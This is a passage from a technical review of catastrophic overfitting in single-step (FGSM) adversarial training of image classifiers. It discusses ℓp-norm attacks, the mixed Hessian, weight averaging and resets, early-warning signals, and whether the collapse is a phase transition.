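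An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about 14 times the 0.13 allowed in the ℓ2 run. In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, a shorter version of the work, Mehouachi and Jabari limit the observation to small perturbations. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed the collapse with an ℓ2 version of FGSM, so the ℓ2 constraint does not always prevent it.

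Between the two lie the ℓp norms, which limit (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The best single step on a linear loss under such a limit is

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

At p = 2 this is the gradient rescaled to length ε, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. For any finite p, a pixel's perturbation changes sign without a jump when its gradient passes through zero. Mehouachi and Jabari point out that this makes the attack a smooth relative of ZeroGrad. But the protection against amplifying small gradients weakens quickly as p grows. With the two-pixel gradient (0.50, 0.01), the second pixel moves 2% as far as the first at p = 2, 27% as far at p = 4 and 88% as far at p = 32.

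Mehouachi and Jabari trained with several fixed values of p for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255. When p was 32 or more, the collapse came later but could still occur. Lower values prevented it but gave less robust networks.

As with ZeroGrad, shorter perturbations confound these results. The Euclidean length of an ℓp perturbation is at most εd^(1/2 − 1/p). On CIFAR-10, this maximum is 78% of the FGSM length at p = 32, equivalent to moving every pixel by 6.2/255, and 37% at p = 8. Plain FGSM stopped collapsing when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cut its step to 5/255. Shorter perturbations alone could therefore explain why the collapse persists at p = 32 and disappears at lower values.

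To choose p automatically, Mehouachi and Jabari measure how many pixels contribute meaningfully to the gradient. They borrow the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where physicists use it to measure how widely an electron spreads out, and adapt it to signed perturbations:

$$PR(g)=\frac{\big(\sum_i g_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i g_i^4},\qquad PR_1(g)=\frac{\big(\sum_i|g_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

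Both range from 1, when a single pixel carries the whole gradient, to d, when all pixels contribute equally. For the spread gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), both are 16/4 = 4. For the concentrated gradient (10, 1, 1, 1), PR₁ is 13²/103, or 1.64, and PR is 103²/10,003, or 1.06. PR₁ also determines the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, whose cosine is

$$\cos\vartheta=\sqrt{\frac{PR_1}{d}}.$$

The cosine is 1 for the spread gradient, so the two attacks point in the same direction. It is 0.64 for the concentrated gradient, which corresponds to an angle of 50 degrees. In that case, most of the FGSM perturbation's length comes from three pixels that matter little. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the collapse occurs when gradients this concentrated are combined with an ℓ∞ constraint.

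They relate the norm to an effective number of dimensions dₑ by requiring d^(1/2 − 1/p) to be about √dₑ. Using PR₁ for dₑ and solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{2}{1-\ln PR_1/\ln d}.$$

The spread gradient then gets an infinite p, which is ordinary FGSM, and the concentrated one gets p = 3.1. Mehouachi and Jabari's adaptive method follows this principle, with entropy as a further measure of concentration. They report robustness competitive with existing methods on standard benchmarks, without added noise or a regularizer. The method is useful, but its results don't establish concentration as the cause, because lowering p also shortens the perturbation.

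Another result in the same work gives "small gradients" a second meaning. Repeating the ℓ2 attack step, each time with the gradient from the new point, settles on one perturbation if

$$K=\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|H\|}{\|g\|_2}<1,$$

where ‖H‖ measures the size of the input Hessian. What counts here is the length of the whole gradient relative to the curvature, and single pixels near zero play no part. If the gradient shrinks and the curvature does not, a single step becomes a less reliable guide to where a multi-step attack would end.

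### The mixed Hessian

The matrix M in the ZeroGrad derivation is called the mixed Hessian. *ZeroGrad* requires only that one of its columns is nonzero. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (ICML 2026) bases its explanation on the whole matrix. It analyses how networks change during adversarial training and concludes that rapid amplification of the mixed Hessian causes the collapse.

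M controls two responses. To first order, a weight change Δθ alters the input gradient, and a change Δδ in the perturbation alters the weight gradient:

$$\Delta(\nabla_x\ell)\approx M^{\top}\Delta\theta,\qquad \Delta(\nabla_\theta\ell)\approx M\,\Delta\delta$$

Together they form a feedback loop. Suppose M doubles. An update of the same size then changes the input gradients twice as much and flips more signs. The new perturbations differ more from the old ones, and because M is larger, that difference changes the weight gradient even more. Later updates therefore vary more, which can flip more signs again. This could turn gradual growth in M into an abrupt change in the network. Small gradients speed up the loop because a smaller change is enough to flip their signs.

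The input Hessian H measures input curvature, which is how the input gradient changes with the image when the weights are fixed, whereas M measures how that gradient changes with the weights when the image is fixed. One can be large while the other is zero. For example, the loss Σθᵢxᵢ, with one weight per pixel, is linear in the image, so H is zero, but M is the identity matrix. Weight updates can flip the signs of the input gradient, but FGSM always finds the worst perturbation because it uses the gradient for the current weights.

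A large mixed Hessian therefore cannot defeat FGSM unless it also makes the loss nonlinear in the image. How it might do so follows from comparing the input gradient at the original image with the one at the perturbed image. An update changes the difference between them by about

$$\big(M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big)^{\top}\Delta\theta.$$

The update adds no nonlinearity if M is the same at both points, as in the linear example, but it can bend the loss surface if M differs between them. A rapidly growing M allows larger differences. The mixed-Hessian explanation depends on this step to connect fast-changing gradients with a failed attack.

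Measuring M directly is impractical. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so on CIFAR-10 the matrix has some 34 billion entries for each image. Researchers can still use double backpropagation to multiply M by chosen vectors, then use several of these products to estimate its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. But M also grows when the whole loss surface becomes steeper. Input gradients grow greatly in an FGSM collapse, so we should expect some growth in M whatever the cause. M's size relative to the gradient is therefore more informative than its size alone.

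To stabilize M, *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* proposes a regularizer based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Penalties of this type commonly compare the network's predictions q on a clean image with its predictions on the perturbed copy. For a small perturbation, such a penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}J^{\top}SJ\,\delta,\qquad S=\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^{\top},$$

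where J contains the gradients of the class scores in the input. With B for the gradients of the scores in the weights, z for the scores and y for the correct label written as zeros and a one, the mixed Hessian of the cross-entropy is

$$M=B^{\top}SJ+\sum_k (q_k-y_k)\,\frac{\partial^2 z_k}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

Because the factor SJ appears in both expressions, a penalty that makes the predictions less sensitive to δ also shrinks the first part of M in that direction. It doesn't act directly on the second part, which is small only when the network is confident and correct. Like GradAlign and ELLE, the penalty would constrain the network only at the points where it is evaluated.

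The paper reports that single-step training with its regularizer consistently matches or surpasses the robustness of multi-step training, and that adding the regularizer to multi-step training further improves robustness. The second result complicates the causal claim. Multi-step training seldom collapses at ordinary radii, so the penalty must improve robustness there by some means other than preventing collapse, which may also contribute to its success with FGSM. If the mixed Hessian causes the collapse, it must grow relative to the gradient before PGD accuracy starts to fall, and only measurements over single batches can establish whether it does.

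## The order of events in the batches around the collapse

The landscape account holds that the network loses its robustness because a curved loss surface has disabled FGSM. If so, the attack should fail measurably before PGD accuracy falls. Records kept once per epoch are too coarse to show this, because an epoch on CIFAR-10 has almost 400 batches and the whole collapse can happen within a single epoch. Pan therefore saved the weights every 100 batches when repeating plain FGSM training, then trained again with checkpoints as little as 25 batches apart.

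### Alignment falls before robustness

At these checkpoints, Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. In three runs, the smoothed cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD-10 accuracy fell only after this decline, over about 75 batches. If both attacks move every pixel by ε, they moved about 10% of the pixels in opposite directions when the decline began and 34% when it ended. Clean accuracy kept rising throughout.

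The landscape account requires this order, but the length of the lead is uncertain. Smoothing spreads a sudden drop over neighbouring checkpoints, so a smoothed curve can start to decline before the underlying values do. In the run with checkpoints every 100 batches, the cosine and PGD-10 accuracy both fell sharply in the same interval, so that run shows no lead. The lead may also differ between runs. Pan notes that adding measurements changes the random numbers that training uses, and therefore which runs collapse.

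*SORA* independently supports this order of events. In one FGSM run, two measures of gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged, around batch 3825.

Even if the cosine reliably changed before PGD-10 accuracy, this would not prove that the failing attack causes the loss of robustness. The cosine changes with every small turn of the gradient, while PGD-10 accuracy changes only when the network's prediction on some image changes, so the cosine would move first even if both reflected the same change in the network. A better test would restart training from the middle of the decline, once with FGSM and once with PGD, on the same batches. If only the FGSM run then collapsed, the weak attack would be necessary for the collapse.

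After the decline, the network had 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255, but PGD-10 broke it. A check with few steps can work, as Wong and colleagues' five-step check caught the collapse in their runs. The three-step attack was too weak, since it can move a pixel by at most 6/255 in total, less than the perturbation radius.

### Which images fail first

Pan also followed 1,000 validation images individually, using the same random starts for PGD-10 at every checkpoint. An image counted as lost if the attack fooled the network at three consecutive checkpoints, and the loss was dated to the first of them. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. PGD-10 accuracy was about 44% before the collapse, so these early losses amount to roughly seven percentage points. Some robustness therefore disappears while the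 cosine is probably still declining, and the two stages overlap.

The images lost early already had smaller margins on clean inputs at the first checkpoint, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the others. A second network, trained independently, lost the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). We would expect this from any gradual loss of robustness, since an image close to the decision boundary needs only a small perturbation to cross it. The order therefore does little to identify the cause, but it shows that the collapse reaches some images before others.

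The change in the weights is also spread out. In one collapsed network, eight large convolutional layers near the output accounted for 58% of the squared change. But when Pan took the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most and restored their earlier values, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the earlier network. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, setting one filter to zero restored most of the alignment, but a deep network may not have a single faulty part like that.

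### A nearly flat path for the training loss

The benchmark's training protocol keeps a running average of the weights and updates it after every batch:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

Here θ stands for the current weights. While these collapsed, the network with averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46%. Pan could therefore take a robust and a collapsed network from the same moment of training and move from one to the other in a straight line:

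$$\theta(s)=\bar\theta+s\,(\theta-\bar\theta),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The test used twelve such pairs, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point on the path. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end (see the section on data features). On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD-10 accuracy, and the sharpest drop began when s was between 0.6 and 0.8. Pan calls such a direction "blind" because moving along it destroys robustness while barely changing the training loss. Minimizing that loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

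This is hard to reconcile with the argument that training moves to a degenerate solution because the loss is lower there. It also seems to conflict with the 2020 ResNet-18 run, in which FGSM accuracy doubled at the collapse. A network that classifies twice as many perturbed images correctly should have a much lower loss on them.

Part of the conflict goes away once we separate accuracy from loss. Suppose the network gives a perturbed image a probability of 0.36 for the correct class, 0.40 for one wrong class and 0.03 for each of the other eight. If the first two probabilities trade places, the prediction becomes correct. With the label smoothing of 0.4 that Pan used, the loss on this image falls by only 3.5%, from 1.81 to 1.75. Without smoothing, it would fall by 10%. Accuracy can therefore jump while the smoothed loss barely changes, if many images are close to the decision boundary.

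The smoothed loss also cannot fall below about 1.44, so a 7.5% change from 1.8 would be more than a third of the distance to that minimum.

Pan's abstract describes a move from the weights just before the collapse to those just after it, but the interpolation starts from the running average of the weights. In these experiments, replacing the current weights with the average raised clean accuracy by 6 points, so the average may also have had a lower training loss than the current weights had before the collapse. If so, the loss of the current weights could have dropped during the collapse without ending below the average's.

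All the results for averaged weights depend on a correction for batch normalization, which rescales the outputs inside the network using stored means and variances. The stored values do not fit the averaged weights, and the averaged network does no better than guessing when it uses them. Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images and reports that the whole effect disappears without this step. I don't think this is a reason to dismiss the result, because recomputing the statistics is normal after averaging weights and does not retrain the network. However, the measured losses may differ from the losses during training along the same path.

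So the interpolation makes a large drop in loss unlikely in this set-up, but it does not show that the collapse leaves the loss unchanged in general. The clearest test would be to interpolate between the current weights shortly before and shortly after a collapse, in a network trained without label smoothing.

### Random drift or a steady push

Pan attributes the collapse to gradient noise, which moves the weights along blind directions until they leave the robust region. Because this movement hardly changes the loss, training does not correct it. A running average of the weights cancels much of the noise, so the averaged network stays robust.

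Pan acknowledges, however, that this random-drift argument does not cover plain FGSM training, where the weights drift with a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. The argument is meant for methods that also penalize differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. But the main evidence, including the declining cosine and the interpolation test, came from plain FGSM training, so the proposed mechanism does not apply to the runs that suggested it.

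A slight slope in the training loss is an obvious candidate for the cause of the persistent bias. The slope could be very small, because steady pushes add up over many updates while random ones partly cancel. Over 300 updates, a steady push one seventeenth the size of the noise in each update moves the weights as far as the noise typically does. The interpolation test cannot exclude a slope this small. The two accounts could both hold if training is drawn towards the masked solution, but much more weakly than the jump in FGSM accuracy suggests. A direct test would measure the average weight update along the drift direction in the batches before the collapse.

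The weight average stays robust during the collapse, but this cannot settle the question because the average changes too slowly. With a decay of 0.9995, it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates. If the weights began to drift 300 updates ago, the average has moved only about 7% as far as they have if the drift is steady, and about 8% if it is a random walk.

The later epochs are more informative. The benchmark's released records include 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10. The averaged weights also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, but never did in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs with usable records, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights. The seven CIFAR-10 runs in which the average never collapsed are the best evidence that averaging cancels some of the harmful change, provided that the current weights collapsed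 early enough to dominate the average and did not recover.

The formal argument for this cancellation is also incomplete. Pan assumes that the displacement along blind directions is stationary, meaning that its typical size does not change over time, but also describes it as growing during training. If it grows like a random walk, the typical size of a simple average over the whole path is about 58% of that of the final displacement, so averaging would reduce the drift but not remove it.

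### Resetting the weights to their running average

If the running average of the weights is still robust when the current weights collapse, training can resume from the average. After each epoch, Pan's repair compares PGD-10 accuracy on validation images with the best value so far. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best, the repair replaces the current weights with the running average. A run can have at most five resets, and they must be at least three epochs apart.

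The threshold comes from a gap in the data. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

Pan added the resets to a single-step method with two penalties on the difference between the class scores for clean and perturbed images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four stayed robust and averaged 50.45%, nearly the same as PGD training with weight averaging in the FastAT Benchmark (50.49%).

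However, only one of the four runs needed a reset. The other seed that had collapsed without resets stayed robust this time without one, so its survival is not evidence that the repair works. Pan also calculates that four successes in four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Experiments on the one seed that needed resets give better evidence of whether they work. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the first reset by one epoch. By then the average included too many collapsed weights, and the run's final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94%, compared with 50.61% at the 8-point threshold. Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of accuracy gave 49.99%. This suggests that returning to the average is what preserves robustness, as long as it happens in time.

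The resets do not help plain FGSM training much. It reached 38.34% with them, about the same as its 37.28% in the benchmark without them. This fits the observation that the average drifts along with the weights, which soon leaves no robust network to return to. The penalized method also did well on CIFAR-100 (27.15%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47%), where it beat every fast method in the benchmark. But it never triggered a reset in those runs, so the penalties account for these results.

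### PertAlign and epsilon overfitting

An alarm that works within an epoch would leave more time to act. The epoch-level statistics that Pan tried on the benchmark's records flagged only 3 of 11 collapses. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is also unreliable, because gaps of 15 points occur in healthy runs too.

In *SORA*'s FGSM run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall 50 batches before the accuracies diverged. PertAlign compares the input gradients at the two ends of the attack step. *SORA* claims in its main text that PertAlign gives the earliest warning, but its appendix describes gradient alignment and ELLE's linearity error as starting to change at the same batch as PertAlign. PertAlign's advantage is therefore that it takes less computation, since the other two need extra passes through the network.

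The share of "abnormal" images, whose loss falls under an FGSM attack, rose only after the accuracies had diverged. Earlier work had found a few such images before the collapse. The two findings are compatible if these early images were too few to change the share noticeably.

*SORA* uses the same two gradients to adjust its attack. It keeps a running average v of the ratio ⟨p, g′⟩/G, which is 1 when the loss is linear along the attack, and sets the largest step for the next batch to

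$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

when v is below 1, and to 2ε otherwise. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. At ε = 8/255, the limit starts to shrink when v falls below 0.68, and it is about 5/255 when v reaches zero. Each batch contributes 5% to v, so the average covers roughly the last 20 batches, which is short enough to respond within a 50-batch lead.

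On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. At the maximum, the method amounts to adding noise to the step size, and it performed about as well as N-FGSM (43.83% and 43.95% under AutoAttack). The limit changed much more on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where the method reached 35.54% and N-FGSM 1.90%.

*SORA* attributes "epsilon overfitting", the network's fit to particular step sizes, to training with a fixed and fairly large step. Kim and colleagues had already blamed training that uses only the largest perturbations. The pattern is striking in one collapsed network trained at 8/255:

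| Size of the test perturbation | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% |

When the researchers trained with a larger radius, the peak in FGSM accuracy moved to larger perturbations. This is good evidence that the collapsed network depends on the radius used in training. But the network had already collapsed, so the pattern could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

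The timing in other runs also suggests this. If errors had been common a short way along the FGSM step, Pan's three-step PGD attack should have landed near them with its first step of 2/255 from the image, but it left accuracy at 86%. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch record, short steps became the most damaging only after robustness had gone. However, the plots around a single image in *SORA* show the decision boundary starting to bend a few updates before the collapse.

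In the paper's tests of its own method, choosing a suitable step size mattered far more than varying it, at least on PathMNIST. Removing the curvature-based limit on step size lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.35%.

### The length of a two-step attack

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found another sign of the collapse, in the Euclidean length of a perturbation. They used the Frank-Wolfe attack, which computes a full FGSM perturbation at each step and mixes it with the current one:

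$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta_k,y;\theta)\big)$$

The first step has γ₀ = 1 and therefore lands on the FGSM point. If the gradient signs at that point are the same as at the image, the second step changes nothing, and the perturbation keeps the maximum length ε√d. Wherever a sign has flipped, the two steps partly cancel and the perturbation gets shorter. With f for the fraction of pixels whose sign flips and γ for the weight of the second step, the length relative to the maximum is

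$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-4f\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}.$$

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call this ratio the distortion. With γ = 2/3, it is 0.95 when 10% of the signs flip and 0.86 when 30% do. In their experiments, collapsed networks always had more than 30% flipped signs, while more robust ones had as few as 10%. These figures are close to the 34% and 10% that follow from Pan's cosines, although those cosines compare FGSM with a longer PGD attack.

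The distortion does not depend on whether the attack succeeds. The two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, but its distortion still revealed the collapse. PertAlign compares gradients at nearly the same two points, so the two signals should usually agree. However, PertAlign accounts for the size of each pixel's gradient, whereas the distortion gives every pixel equal weight and can drop when many tiny gradients change sign.

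Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that the distortion was high around epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and shifted towards lower values around epoch 23, as the collapse began. In their plots by epoch, the drop in distortion mirrors the drop in PGD accuracy, but the plots do not show whether one drop came a few batches before the other.

They nevertheless built a training method on this distortion measure. At the start of each epoch, the method averages the distortion over a few batches, then adds two attack steps if the average is below a threshold or halves the number of steps if it is above. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack and training took 16.9 minutes, compared with 45.38% and 49.8 minutes for PGD-10 training. A check at the start of an epoch could miss a collapse that begins and ends within that epoch, so much of the protection probably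 comes from the extra attack steps.

### How far ahead each signal changes

| Signal | Measured by | Cost beyond FGSM training | Lead over the fall in PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of FGSM and PGD directions | Pan | A PGD attack | 200–300 batches after smoothing, none visible at 100-batch intervals |
| PertAlign | *SORA* | Almost none | About 50 batches in one run |
| Gradient alignment | *SORA* | One more gradient | About 50 batches in the same run |
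| ELLE's linearity error | *SORA* | Extra forward passes | About 50 batches in the same run |
| Share of "abnormal" images | *SORA* | One more forward pass | None |
| Two-step distortion | Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | One more gradient | Unknown, because the record is by epoch |

The longest lead in the table is shorter than one epoch, so engineers would need to check these signals within epochs to benefit from it. The leads come from only a few runs on CIFAR-10 and may not hold for other datasets or training methods.

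One of Pan's collapsed runs might not have triggered most of these alarms. At the end of training, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was 0.854, and PGD-10 accuracy on validation images was 59.2%. On test images, accuracy was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution. But the two evaluations differ in the number of attack steps as well as the images, so gradient masking strong enough to defeat ten steps but not fifty could also explain the gap. It would also explain the high cosine, because two attacks that follow the same misleading gradients can agree closely.

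## Whether the collapse is a phase transition

A network can train with FGSM for twenty epochs without visible trouble and then lose its robustness within a few hundred batches. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that the gradient alignment "experiences a phase transition" during the collapse. In physics, the term has a stricter meaning than "sudden change", with consequences that researchers could test on networks.

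### What makes a change a phase transition

Ice melts when its temperature passes 0 °C. Temperature is the control parameter, which an experimenter can set. The order parameter is a quantity that shows which state the material is in, such as how regularly its molecules are arranged. The order parameter changes abruptly when the control parameter crosses a threshold.

The change is this abrupt only because a piece of ice contains so many molecules. In a simple model with two states and N units, the probability of finding the system in the new state at a setting λ of the control parameter is

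$$P(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-N(\lambda-\lambda_c)}},$$

where λ_c is the threshold. This probability rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4/N, which is 0.44 for ten units and 0.0044 for a thousand. A true jump exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system.

Melting is a first-order transition, in which a barrier separates the two states. Because of this barrier, water can stay liquid below 0 °C until a crystal forms. Its state therefore depends on its history as well as its temperature, which is called hysteresis. In a continuous transition, the order parameter falls to zero without a jump, as the magnetization of a magnet does when it heats up, and the system recovers very slowly from disturbances near the threshold.

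For the collapse, the perturbation radius ε is the natural control parameter, and the order parameter could be gradient alignment or another measure of how linear the loss is. The system size could be the number of weights or the number of training images.

### Three uses of the term

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the term for an abrupt change over training time. In their ResNet-18 run, alignment dropped within an epoch while ε stayed fixed. They compared this with an earlier finding that ordinary training learns increasingly complex functions, but did not propose a theory of the threshold. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) applies the term to a rise in robustness instead. In its simulations on synthetic data, the network at first learned mainly non-robust features and had no robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, it began to learn robust features and its robust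 accuracy rose.

"Phase transition" can also refer to a threshold in a training setting, such as the radius or the step size. This use is closer to the term's meaning in physics, because an experimenter can train at different values of the setting and compare the results.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, use the term in an asymptotic sense. They asked how strong an attack must be before adversarial training behaves differently from training on clean images. For linear regression with d input values, n training examples and perturbations of limited Euclidean length, they proved that the critical strength ε* is of the order of √(d/n). The weights follow practically the same path in both kinds of training if the attack strength ε is far below ε*, meaning that ε/ε* goes to zero as the dataset grows. The paths differ if the ratio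 goes to infinity. Xing and colleagues point out that ε* is only an order of magnitude, unlike a melting point, which is an exact value.

For deep networks, ε* is defined as the largest radius at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than an ordinary network's loss on clean test images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's clean test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so ε* is about 0.5/255.

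FGSM training collapses at radii much larger than ε*. Xing and colleagues tried six radii between 1/255 and 16/255, and the smallest that caused collapse was 8/255. When they used only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, ε* rose to 3.3/255 and the smallest collapsing radius rose to 12/255. The smaller dataset thus raised ε* more than sixfold, but it raised the collapse radius at most threefold, even allowing for the gaps between the tested radii. Staying below ε* may prevent the collapse, but ε* does not predict the radius at which it begins.

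No published work appears to derive the collapse as a phase transition, with an order parameter, a critical radius and a large-network limit, so the term has so far only described the collapse. In 2021, Golgooni and colleagues noted that existing explanations did not account for its suddenness. The 2026 paper *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, whose analysis of the mixed Hessian comes closest to a dynamical theory, still describes the fundamental cause as poorly understood.

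### Failure radii

The evidence for a threshold in ε comes mainly from experiments that repeat training at many radii:

| Method and data | Works up to | Fails at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | Larger radii | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| FGSM-RS, CIFAR-10 | 9/255 | 10/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images | 4/255 | 8/255 | Xing and colleagues |
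| FGSM, CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | 8/255 | 12/255 | Xing and colleagues |
| N-FGSM with default settings, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | All smaller radii tested | 16/255 | de Jorge and colleagues |
| N-FGSM with default settings, WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | All smaller radii tested | 10/255 | de Jorge and colleagues |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw two-step PGD training and "free" adversarial training collapse, at larger radii than FGSM training. Free training reuses each batch several times and updates the perturbation and the weights together.

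For FGSM-RS, the change between 9/255 and 10/255 looks sharp. Accuracy under PGD at 10/255 averaged 0% over five seeds, so all five runs must have collapsed. Even if all five runs survived at 9/255, that would be compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 45%, so the transition could be wider than it looks in the table.

The threshold also depends on how long training lasts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Bai Li and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS at 8/255, below the 30-epoch threshold, using 25 seeds and a planned length of 100 epochs. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that FGSM training collapsed around epoch 30 and FGSM-RS training around epoch 180. A random start may therefore delay the collapse without making training stable.

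This leaves two ways to interpret a failure radius. There may be a critical radius below which training never collapses. Or the expected time to collapse may get shorter as ε grows, so that the apparent threshold is the radius at which this time matches the length of the run. Only the first would resemble a melting point. To tell them apart, researchers would need to train for several hundred epochs at radii just below the apparent threshold and record when each run collapses.

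The risk of collapse per epoch probably rises during training. If the risk were constant and half of all runs survived 30 epochs, about a fifth would survive 70, or five of the 25, but none did. However, the 100-epoch runs also used a different learning-rate schedule.

Other results do not fit a single threshold in ε. The ImageNet runs at 6/255 give conflicting results on whether plain FGSM or FGSM-RS collapses. At a fixed ε, the outcome also depends on the strength of injected patterns, and Huang and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the images' gradients. A critical radius would therefore have to depend on the data, the attack and the training schedule.

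### A feedback loop that could make the change abrupt

Training against a strong attack such as PGD limits the curvature of the loss, because the attack finds the high-loss points that curvature creates. As curvature grows, FGSM gets weaker and limits it less, so the curvature can grow faster. This would explain why Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured curvature that levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM.

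An invented model shows how this loop can turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Let c be the fraction of its predicted gain that FGSM loses to negative curvature, which is ε|κ|/(2G) in the quadratic approximation. The attack's remaining strength is 1 − c. Suppose that learning useful features raises c at a constant rate g, and that training on the perturbed images lowers it in proportion to both c and the attack's remaining strength:

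$$\frac{dc}{dt}=g-r\,c\,(1-c)$$

The constant r sets how strongly training restrains the curvature. This restraint is greatest at c = ½, where FGSM begins to step past the peak of the loss. With r = 1, its maximum is 0.25, and the outcome depends on g:

| Upward push g | Stable value of c | Value beyond which c runs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.26 | None | Always runs away |

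A small increase in g, from 0.24 to 0.26, therefore removes the stable state. Even then, the failure looks sudden because c barely moves near ½, where the push and restraint almost cancel. If c starts at 0, it spends 57% of its time between 0.4 and 0.6 before reaching 1, where FGSM gains nothing.

The same growth in curvature has a larger effect at a larger radius, so g increases with ε and the model has a critical radius. With PGD, the attack would stay strong and the restraint would be roughly rc, so c would settle at g/r however large it was at the start.

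The model shows only that the loop could produce a threshold. Nobody has measured g or r in a real network, and a single number cannot describe curvature in every direction and around every image. The few "abnormal" images that appear before the collapse are consistent with a loop that starts small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a penalty that suppresses these images and reports that it prevents the collapse. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, the version of this method with added noise reached 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so some runs probably failed.

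### Does training slow down before the collapse?

In the model, c returns to its stable value more and more slowly as g approaches 0.25, which is called critical slowing down. *Learning from the past* (2024), a study of early warning signals, explains that critical slowing down appears in noisy data as rising variance and rising lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next.

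Pan reports both signs in two FGSM runs. During the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions increased by a factor of 150 to 280, and the cosine's lag-1 autocorrelation rose from about 0.7 to 0.88.

These two increases do not match in the simplest model of slowing down. Suppose each deviation from equilibrium is φ times the previous one plus independent noise of variance σ². The autocorrelation is then φ, and the variance is

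$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

Raising φ from 0.7 to 0.88 increases the variance only 2.3-fold, so most of the observed increase must come from something else, such as stronger noise or the decline of the cosine itself. The cosine falls from 0.79 to 0.32, and values spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of 0.14. If the cosine normally fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.01, the decline alone would increase the variance about 180-fold. It would also raise the autocorrelation. Pan does not mention removing this trend before calculating the statistics. The increases in variance and autocorrelation could therefore reflect the same decline and not be separate evidence of a transition.

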